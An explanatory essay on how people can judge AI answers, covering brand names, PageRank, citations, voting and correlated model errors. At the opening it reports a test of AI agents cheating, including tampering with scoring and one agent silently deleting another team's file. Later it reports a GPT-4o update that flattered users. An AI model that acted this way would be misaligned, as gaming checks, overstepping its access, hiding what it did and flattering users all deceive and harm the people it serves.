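A company's models can also behave very differently from one another. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. An agent counted as cheating if, for example, it tampered with the scoring or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent that had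 to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The average is about 30%, which doesn't describe any of them well. Google had the same reputation to protect in each case, and presumably did not want any of its models to delete other people's files. A user who knows the exact model can look up its result, but one who knows only that she is using Gemini could be using any of the three, and a company can change the model behind a name without telling its users.

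The test measures conduct on tasks, not factual accuracy, so an agent that never cheats may still be wrong about ibuprofen. The scenarios also give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rates don't show how often they would cheat in everyday use. On this measure, though, someone could learn a good deal from OpenAI's and Anthropic's names and much less from Google's. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs, and according to Faisal the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

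### One model under two names

Universities have begun to offer chatbots under their own names that run on another company's model, so researchers can compare how people judge much the same system under two brands. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 students and employees at a large German university in spring 2025. An earlier paper that set out the survey plan, Hannig, Bush and colleagues (2025), *Campus AI vs Commercial AI*, describes the university's chatbot as ChatGPT supplied through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The chatbot had the university's logo and colours, and its default model was GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT at the time.

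The main comparison covers the 116 people who regularly used both. They rated each system on scales from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| False or made-up answers noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Care taken over possible errors | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 |

People trusted the university's chatbot more and thought it made fewer mistakes, but they didn't find it more useful and reported taking about as much care with it. Only the differences in trust, false answers and privacy were statistically significant.

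The researchers then gave both systems 50 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a much larger test of spotting false answers, the university's chatbot did slightly better, with 71.9% against 70.1%. Neither result gives much support to the users' impression that the university's chatbot made fewer things up.

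The study can't establish that the logo raised trust. Everyone rated the university's chatbot first. ChatGPT also offered web search and file uploads, people used it more for private purposes, and it constantly displayed a warning about mistakes, which the university showed only on its login page. When the researchers compared 70 people who used only the university's chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT, the difference in trust was no longer significant.

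People who thought highly of the university trusted its chatbot more than others did, but they also trusted ChatGPT more, and the gap in trust between the two was about the same as for everyone else. They may just be more trusting in general. This result counts against the simplest explanation of the gap, that the logo lent the chatbot the university's reputation, because the gap should then have been wider among these people. A proper test of the label would show randomly chosen people identical answers under different names.

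Users had better reason to worry less about privacy than to trust the answers. The university kept chats out of model training and collected as little data as it could. It controlled both and could make promises about them, but putting its logo on GPT-4o gave it no control over whether the answers were right.

### What a brand is still good for

A well-known name is some evidence that a company has resources. A company with a large income can pay specialists to test its models and can fix the faults that users report. It would also lose the money it spent building its name if people stopped trusting it. An unknown firm with an equally polished app may have neither the income nor such an investment to lose.

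The company's name is also evidence about average quality, so it helps people choose between assistants. Someone choosing an agent to work unattended would benefit from considering Gray Swan's results, even if she knew only which company had made the agent.

A company's fear of damaging its reputation probably protects users most against failures that are likely to become public and that the company can do something about. Ibuprofen and lisinopril are both common drugs, so many people must ask about taking them together. If an assistant's standard answer put some of them in hospital, newspapers would probably report it and the company could lose far more than a few subscriptions, so it has good reason to check that answer. The woman can take some comfort from this, but someone asking about two rare drugs would have much less reason to rely on the company's name.

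## Links and citations

Links to a website come from other people who saw the site, decided it was worth mentioning and linked to it from their own pages, whereas a company puts its own name on its products. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) presented Google, which ranked web pages using millions of these links. Nobody has linked to an answer that an assistant has just written. The assistant adds its own links to the pages it cites, and these look much like the older signal, but they don't show that other people found the answer worth mentioning.

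### How PageRank scores a page

PageRank, the measure behind Google's ranking, gives a page a high score if many pages link to it, or if a few high-scoring ones do. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. In the version of the formula where all the scores add up to 1, the score of page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over every page q that links to p)

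Here N is the number of pages on the web, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. Brin and Page explain the idea with an imaginary surfer who clicks a random link with probability d and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of the surfer's visits it gets in the long run.

Suppose the whole web is three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Then

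PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)

PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2

PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

Each score depends on the others, so a computer starts by giving every page a score of one third and recalculates until the scores stop changing. After one round, the scores for A, B and C are 0.33, 0.19 and 0.48, and they settle at about 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as much because C passes everything to A, while A splits its score between B and C.

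The formula takes no account of what is written on the pages. C would still come first if every fact on it were false.

### What a link is evidence of

Brin and Page reasoned that Yahoo's homepage, then one of the most visited on the web, was unlikely to link to a poor page. That is plausible, but people link to pages for many reasons. They may find a page useful or funny, and a blogger who links to an article to attack it still raises its score. A link is therefore decent evidence that someone thought a page was worth visiting, but weaker evidence that the page is accurate.

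PageRank also gives a page one score for all subjects, so a heavily linked page can rank high on a subject where it has no authority. The woman with the sore back does something similar when she trusts an assistant about ibuprofen because it was right about tax. *Topic-Sensitive PageRank* (Haveliwala, 2002) proposed giving each page 16 scores, one for each main category of a web directory compiled by volunteers. For the health score, the bored surfer jumps only to pages that the directory lists under health. If B were the only health page in the three-page web, every jump would land on it and its score would rise from 0.21 to 0.29. For each query, the search engine estimates which subjects the query belongs to and weights the 16 scores accordingly.

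The rankings for different subjects had little in common. Over 35 test queries, the two most similar subjects, games and sports, shared an average of 18% of their top 20 results. Some of that difference arises because the method is designed to favour pages close to each category, but the low overlap still suggests that a single overall score hides large differences between subjects.

Links also became worth faking. Spammers created many bogus pages that all linked to one target. Some spammers posted copies of Unix manuals that contained hidden links to spam, and honest people linked to these copies without noticing. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. They inspected 1,250 sites by hand and chose 178 that were free of spam and had a clearly identifiable owner, such as a university,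 a government body or a company. Only these sites received a starting score, which spread along their links and weakened with each step.

TrustRank extends trust from known institutions to the sites they link to, much as Levy thinks people do. The researchers tested it on 31 million sites, sorted by score into 20 groups, and inspected a sample from each. Almost 20% of the usable sample sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, and the share reached 50% further down. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam. Near the bottom of the ranking, TrustRank couldn't separate good sites from bad ones because there were too few links. The researchers also checked only for spam, and a site that isn't spam can still be wrong.

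### Popular sites and accurate sites

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google later compared links with accuracy directly. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), they scored websites by how many of their facts were correct. Their software extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA.

Nobody could look up that many facts, so the researchers estimated the accuracy of the facts and the sites together. In the basic version, they first assumed that every site was right 80% of the time and calculated the most probable value of each fact from the sites that stated it. They then rescored each site by how many of its facts looked correct, and repeated both steps. They also had to allow for misreadings by the software, which were far more common than mistakes on the pages. Otherwise an accurate site's score would drop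 whenever the software misread it.

Across 2,000 randomly chosen websites, accuracy and PageRank were almost unrelated. The team also manually checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 gossip sites the team looked at, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

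The figure of 20 out of 85 means little without knowing how many sites overall score above 0.5, so the comparison across 2,000 sites is better evidence. The method also could not assess advice about ibuprofen, though it could catch a Yahoo forum answer that gave New Zealand as the home of Catherine Zeta-Jones, who was born in Wales. Sites that copied an error from one another might look accurate, and the researchers could not yet detect copying across billions of pages.

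If links and accuracy are unrelated, a page's high rank isn't evidence that a particular claim on it is true. Links can still keep spam out of the results, but readers need another way to judge which of the remaining pages is right.

### Why an answer has no links of its own

An assistant writes its answer about lisinopril and ibuprofen moments before the woman reads it. Nobody else has seen that text, so nobody can have linked to it, and PageRank has no links to score it by. More than 13 million of the sites in the TrustRank study had no incoming links, and all of them received the same minimum score. If answers were web pages, a correct one and a dangerous one would also receive the same score.

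Even if people could recommend an answer after reading it, the next person to ask might get a different one. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked five AI search systems yes-or-no questions and repeated them five minutes later. Between 9% and 27% of the answers changed between yes, no and mixed, although the researchers had turned the systems' randomness down as far as the settings allowed. For example, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, first answered no and then yes when asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre.

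Assistants that search the web therefore draw on the authority of existing pages by citing them. But people who link to a page could read it first, while the people who wrote the cited pages have never seen the assistant's answer. Anyone can also add links to good pages, and Gyöngyi and colleagues noted that spam pages often contain them. If a fourth page, D, joined the three-page web and linked to A and C, its score would be 0.15/4, or about 0.04, however good A and C were. PageRank gives a page no direct credit for the pages it links to, but a reader who is impressed by a row of famous names under an answer gives the answer credit for citing them.

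### Which pages assistants cite

The pages assistants cite differ a good deal from those an ordinary search returns. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the ordinary results or the AI Overview appeared in both, or about three shared pages in lists of nine. The overlap between AI Overviews and Gemini was even smaller, at 11%, although both are Google products.

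Google's ordinary results resembled Bing's even less, so little overlap does not by itself mean worse sources. The top result in ordinary search came from one of the web's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. The AI systems were also less likely to cite government and educational institutions, but no more likely to cite sites with security threats.

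Some of these differences have nothing to do with quality. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, and all of them block the crawler Google uses to collect material for Gemini. A respected publisher may be missing from a list of citations because of its policy towards AI companies.

Other researchers disagree about how obscure the sources are. Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries and found that 81% to 86% of the sites their AI systems cited were among the million most visited, compared with 89% for Google's ordinary search. That fits the finding that assistants favour lesser-known sites. But when searching was optional for GPT-4o, the sites it cited tended to be more popular than Google's. Among sites in the top million, the median world rank was 1,124th for GPT-4o, 2,352nd for Google and 5,647th for Perplexity's Sonar. GPT-4o usually cited nothing,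 so its median describes a small and perhaps unusual set of answers.

The kind of site cited varies as well. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, asked 300 questions about consumer electronics. Independent media and review sites made up 65% of the sources that Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited, and social sites 1%. For Google's ordinary search, the figures were 41% and 34%. Google's AI search answers seem to rely much more on social material. In *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026), video and community sites received a median of 21% of the citations on Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, compared with 0.6% to 9.2% on ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. Those figures come from a single company's index of AI answers, but the contrast appeared in every industry it covered. Users therefore can't assume that what they have learned about one assistant's citations applies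 to another's.

Assistants also cite pages that other AI systems wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through the assistants' ordinary interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them. A detection program classed about 16% of these as AI-written. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

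The true share is probably higher. In the researchers' tests, the program flagged none of 200 texts written by people, but it missed 31% of articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. An AI-written page may be a careful summary that an expert has reviewed. If nobody has reviewed it, though, the citation adds little, because the assistant is supporting its own text with text from a similar system.

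A familiar site name is some protection against this. The 25 sites the assistants cited most often, including Wikipedia and several government sites, received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. Most of the other sites appeared only once or twice in the study, so a user would rarely see one often enough to form an opinion of it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Vykopal and colleagues in which 71.4% to 86.3% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic.

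### Whether the cited pages support the claims

A good page isn't evidence for a claim it doesn't contain. On the day of Jake Paul's boxing match against Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview named Paul as the winner before the fight had taken place. It cited several sources, but Grossman and colleagues found that only one supported the claim, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

An assistant can cite a page that doesn't exist, or a real page that doesn't support what it wrote. Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references, but unsupported claims now seem to be the bigger problem, at least in medicine. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three Chinese models on unsolved biomedical research questions. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, except those cited by GLM-5.1, which produced few citations. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported it in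 part and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6%.

The large middle group may be the hardest for a lay reader to deal with. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that a few days of ibuprofen should be fine with lisinopril, and cites a page about ibuprofen and kidney damage. The page is relevant, but if it never mentions lisinopril, it supports only part of the claim. She would have to read closely to notice the omission, and she might not know that it matters.

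Other audits give quite different rates:

- *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which search for longer and write full reports.
- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test on 100 doctoral-level research tasks in which OpenAI Deep Research scored 78% and Claude with search scored 94%. In another set of 100 tasks, taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality.
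- According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Xu and colleagues found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 separate claims.

Citation failure rates range from 6% to 60%, and much of that spread probably comes from differences between the tests. Some researchers count citations and others count claims, and a strict judge will fail a citation that a lenient one accepts as partial support. Newer systems may also be better than those in the 2025 audit. Still, given this range, a user can't safely assume that a citation supports the sentence it follows.

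Supported claims tend to be more accurate. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT's claims had an average factuality score of 3.47 when their citations supported them, and 3.33 when the support came from a page that ChatGPT had found in its search but not cited. Claims with no support in either place were less factual. The small gap between the first two scores suggests that having evidence for a claim matters much more for accuracy than citing it.

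A bad citation is not a reliable sign of a bad answer. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer was based on evidence. It treats miscitation as an error in matching claims to papers, separate from errors in reasoning. An assistant may know the right answer and attach the wrong paper to it.

### Displayed citations and opened ones

People trust an answer more when it has citations, even if the citations are irrelevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran an experiment with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and others saw five. Some participants' citations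 were web pages that a search had found for that answer, while others' were pages from other people's questions.

Citations raised participants' trust in answers, and one citation raised it as much as five. The researchers report that random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The effect seems to have depended on participants not checking the citations. When they had checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

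Even the relevant citations played no part in GPT-4's answers, because the researchers searched for them afterwards. Participants couldn't have known this, since an answer looks the same on the screen whether it was based on the cited page or the citation was added later.

Few participants checked the citations. Each citation appeared as a number, and its web address showed only when someone moved the mouse over it. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did it at least once. The experiment recorded only mouse movements, so participants presumably read a cited page for an even smaller share of answers. There is little evidence on how often people open citations in everyday use. These participants were paid two dollars to ask whatever they liked, and someone worried about their health might check more often.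 Those who checked also trusted the answers less, although this may be because doubtful people are more likely to check.

Readers can learn very little about an answer from the presence of citations they don't open, because nearly every answer has citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos found them in 91.2% of the responses they collected. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, 800 of them right, and cites sources for 92% of the right claims and 88% of the wrong ones. Then 736 right claims and 176 wrong ones have citations, so a claim with a citation is right 80.7% of the time, compared with 80% for all claims.

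Opening the page changes the odds much more. Suppose every claim now has a citation, and the cited page supports 90% of the right claims and 30% of the wrong ones, perhaps because some pages are themselves mistaken. Then 78% of the citations would hold up, which is within the range that the audits found. Before a reader opens the page, the claim has an 80% chance of being right. If she finds the claim there, it is one of 720 right claims or 60 wrong ones, so the chance rises to 92%. If the page doesn't support the claim, the chance drops to 36%.

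These numbers are invented, and they apply only if she can tell whether a page supports a claim. For many claims she can. For example, she doesn't need to know pharmacology to see whether a health service's page advises against taking ibuprofen with lisinopril. But she may still draw the wrong conclusion if the advice depends on her age or kidney function and the page doesn't mention either.

ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per response in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, and a user who read them all would lose most of the convenience of asking an assistant. But only one claim could hurt the woman, and she can open the page cited for it. If the page covers both drugs and comes from a publisher she has good reason to trust, she can rely on it instead of the assistant for that claim. The published text is the same for every reader, and pharmacists can read and correct it.

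## Agreement among people and among models

An assistant's brand is the same on every answer, but agreement can vary from one answer to the next. A second assistant may agree with what the first wrote about tax and contradict what it wrote about ibuprofen. Agreement may therefore help the woman with the sore back judge her particular answer. How much it helps depends on whether the sources that agree would have made the same mistake.

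### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how far a vote can improve on a single judgment. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, choose between two answers. Each judge is right with probability p, and they judge independently, so one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

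where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right.

If eleven judges are each independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at least six of them are. The chance of exactly six is 462 × 0.7^6 × 0.3^5, or about 13%, and adding the chances for seven to eleven gives a 92% chance that the majority is right. With three such judges, the chance is only 78%. Adding judges brings the majority closer to certainty if each is right more than half the time, but makes it less reliable if each is right less than half the time. If each of the eleven is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

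The size of the majority matters too. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, each vote from a judge who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds by 7/3, and opposing votes cancel out. A 6–5 majority is therefore right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge, while an 8–3 majority is right almost 99% of the time.

All of this assumes independence, and real judges often have correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same questions more often than chance would produce. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always go wrong together. Then n judges are worth about

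n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The reasoning is that averaging n independent votes divides their random variation by n, while correlation multiplies what is left by 1 + (n − 1)r. Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.44 are worth 9/4.52, or about two. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.3 in this case.

### Experts who follow one another

Goldman used the idea of independence to argue that a novice should not simply side with the larger group of experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. A follower is as likely to repeat a false claim from the guru as a true one, so by Bayes' rule his agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. Neither does the agreement of a thousand more like him. Goldman held that another believer adds weight only if he is more likely to agree with the guru when the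 guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) accepts that "going by the numbers" is often a bad idea. But he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could count in at least one way, because people choose whom to follow. Suppose a hundred patients never question their cardiologist, but each picked him after comparing several. Their choice is some evidence that he knows about the heart, even though they add no independent evidence about it themselves.

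Coady also draws on the economics of information cascades, in which people decide in turn and can see earlier choices. Suppose people are choosing between two restaurants, and each has private evidence that points to the better one 70% of the time. If the first two people choose the same restaurant, the third should follow them even if her own evidence points the other way, and so should everybody after her. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they split, their choices cancel out and the next two people are in the same position as the first two.

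The whole queue therefore ends up at the better restaurant in 0.49/0.58 of cases, or 84%, so a hundred people who all agree are about as reliable as five independent judges. Goldman is right that most of the queue adds nothing, but someone who joins it will still do better than by relying on one person's evidence. This fits Coady's concluding, qualified defence of going by the numbers.

### Votes on answers that voters can't check

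Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is the best-known website for public voting on AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same scoring method, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them when their answers don't differ in style.

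Arena's visitors don't see one another's votes before they choose, so they can't follow a leader or a crowd. But they can still make the same mistake if the same features of an answer mislead them all. *RSI Arena* found that people prefer longer answers with more formatting. Since May 2025, Arena's default ranking has adjusted for length, headings, lists and bold text. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which examines about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed site called Compar:IA, points out that such rankings measure preference and not, directly, factual accuracy. It also notes that the study behind Arena's adjustment couldn't determine whether style biased voters or was a real sign of quality.

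Voters do respond to accuracy, though. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using an AI judge to score every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. Voters valued accuracy most, although they differed widely in how much weight they gave it. Voters choose their own questions, and many presumably ask about things they can partly judge. The result also depends on the AI judge. When a second AI judge rescored a sample, the two put an estimated 81% of answers in the same broad band of low, middling or high accuracy.

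The same data show that even a perfect ranking of models could reveal little about a single answer. Better models gave more accurate answers on average, but differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the other 91% was between answers from the same model. Some of that 91% must come from the judge's own mistakes, and some from questions that are hard for every model. The woman can't tell from the ranking whether her question is hard, whatever makes it hard.

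Fradkin and colleagues also simulated a service that picks, from ten models' answers, the one a particular user would like best. They estimated that its choices would beat the most popular single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% of the time. Yet the models it chose did worse on tests, averaging 63 on an index of benchmark results, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Companies can also raise a model's leaderboard rank without improving the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that it let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. To test the effect of this practice, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other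 models ranked between them.

A company that tests 27 identical models and publishes only the top score can expect to gain about 20 points by chance. The margins of error in that experiment imply that chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, two standard deviations above the mean. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of votes, a difference no user would notice, but it is enough to overtake several rivals.

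In another of the team's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test of Arena-style questions, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome. However, the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The practices the researchers describe date from early 2025 and may have changed.

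### Ratings and flattery

Most assistants let users rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and companies can use these ratings in training. In reinforcement learning, a company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The training for this update included a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

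OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score based on these ratings, together with several other changes, had weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear) in check. The assessment doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

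OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update based on the users' reaction, and began to withdraw it three days later.

More votes would not have prevented this. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company could have asked as many as it liked. But Condorcet's theorem guarantees a better verdict from a bigger crowd only if people's errors are independent, and most people enjoy hearing that they are right, which pushes their ratings in the same direction. A larger sample would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but it would not have reduced the shared error.

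People can spot flattery when it is obvious. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Some participants got a version that took their side once they had given an opinion, and others got one that kept presenting both sides. Each version came in a complimentary tone and a neutral one. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how authentic the chatbot seemed:

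| | Took the participant's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Compliments made the chatbot's agreement look insincere, but when its tone was neutral, participants found it more authentic if it agreed with them. The differences were modest, and the effect on trust was small and indirect, through how authentic the chatbot seemed. The experiment also couldn't test whether people accepted false statements, because its topic, driverless cars, is a matter of opinion. It does suggest that people are least likely to question agreement when the tone is neutral. If the woman asks whether a few days of ibuprofen would surely be fine and an assistant calmly agrees, she may not consider that her wording influenced the answer.

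### When votes work

Votes are much better evidence when the voters have found out for themselves whether an answer worked. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the correct answers came to follow the reliable assistants. Running code gives people similar feedback. They see whether the program sorts the file or crashes, so they can vote on the result rather than on how the answer looked.

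Users also run the same code on different data, which makes their tests partly independent. Suppose a program fails on 5% of files. One person who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong. If 100 people each try it on a file of their own, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will see it fail. If all 100 use the sample file from the instructions, they are only repeating the same test. And if the fault is a security hole, any number of satisfied users could run the program without noticing it.

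The same reasoning applies to recipes, driving directions and instructions for unblocking a sink, but not to advice about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, because feeling fine afterwards is little evidence that the combination is safe. Votes from a thousand pharmacists would be much stronger evidence than votes from a thousand patients, provided the pharmacists had not all relied on the same reference book.

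### When two models agree

The woman could also put her question to a second assistant. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer, and she would see only that they agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often this happens. If the models' error rates are p1 and p2, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

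p1p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The product p1p2 is the chance that two independent models would both be wrong. The rest is what correlation adds.

Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions, and an answer they agree on is right 99.4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 2.5% of questions, five times as many, and an answer they agree on is right 97.3% of the time. Both can be wrong on at most 5% of questions, because the better model is wrong on only 5%. At that limit, an answer they agree on is right 94.7% of the time, which is no better than the 95% the better model achieves alone.

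The value of agreement among models therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, and they overlap a good deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

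Comparing the overlap with random choice exaggerates the models' similarity, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. But the overlap was also larger for models from the same company, and larger still for pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The models in the study are now old, but if the pattern has continued, today's more accurate assistants have a larger proportion of their mistakes in common.

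Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. They tested 15 models from five families, whose inner workings are open to researchers. For this comparison, they trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity, rather than its written answers, whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

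The drop in correlation achieved so little because about half of the shared errors came from the formula's p1p2 term, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. Mixing families does not reduce that term. A second assistant that is independent but often wrong may be less useful than an accurate one with a similar history to the first. Mixing families might still help more with written answers from current assistants.

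### Panels of models

Even a larger panel of models may not outvote the errors they share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

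The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine of them were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When Kohli had the same nine choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44, the figure used in the worked example above, and the panel did worse than its best member (92.7% against 95.5%). Questions that are hard for everyone accounted for less than a seventh of the shortfall on the sentence pairs. In each of the three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest, at 0.60. Kohli estimates that human readers' errors overlap less, so a panel of ten would be equivalent to four to six independent judges.

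Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the panel's errors may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't share. Law exams have firmer answers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, without internet access, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* A majority vote of the models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

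The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, so a user who didn't know which was best would have gained almost ten points by taking their majority vote. But if their errors had been independent, the majority of 15 models that accurate would have been right about 98% of the time.

The questions that nearly every model got wrong help to explain the overlap. Some depended on a 2024 court ruling too recent for the models' training data, and others on a document that nobody had given them. In other cases the right answer was "none of the above" or "both", and the models chose a more concrete option. One question was defective, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Lawyers might have looked up the ruling or asked for the document, but the fifteen models had no internet access, so they all had to guess, and their guesses were similar.

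A vote cannot give the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong, so the share of such questions limits the accuracy of any panel. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this share across models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems where the models had to produce their own answers, all 67 models failed on 17 (5.2%), so no vote among them could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems.

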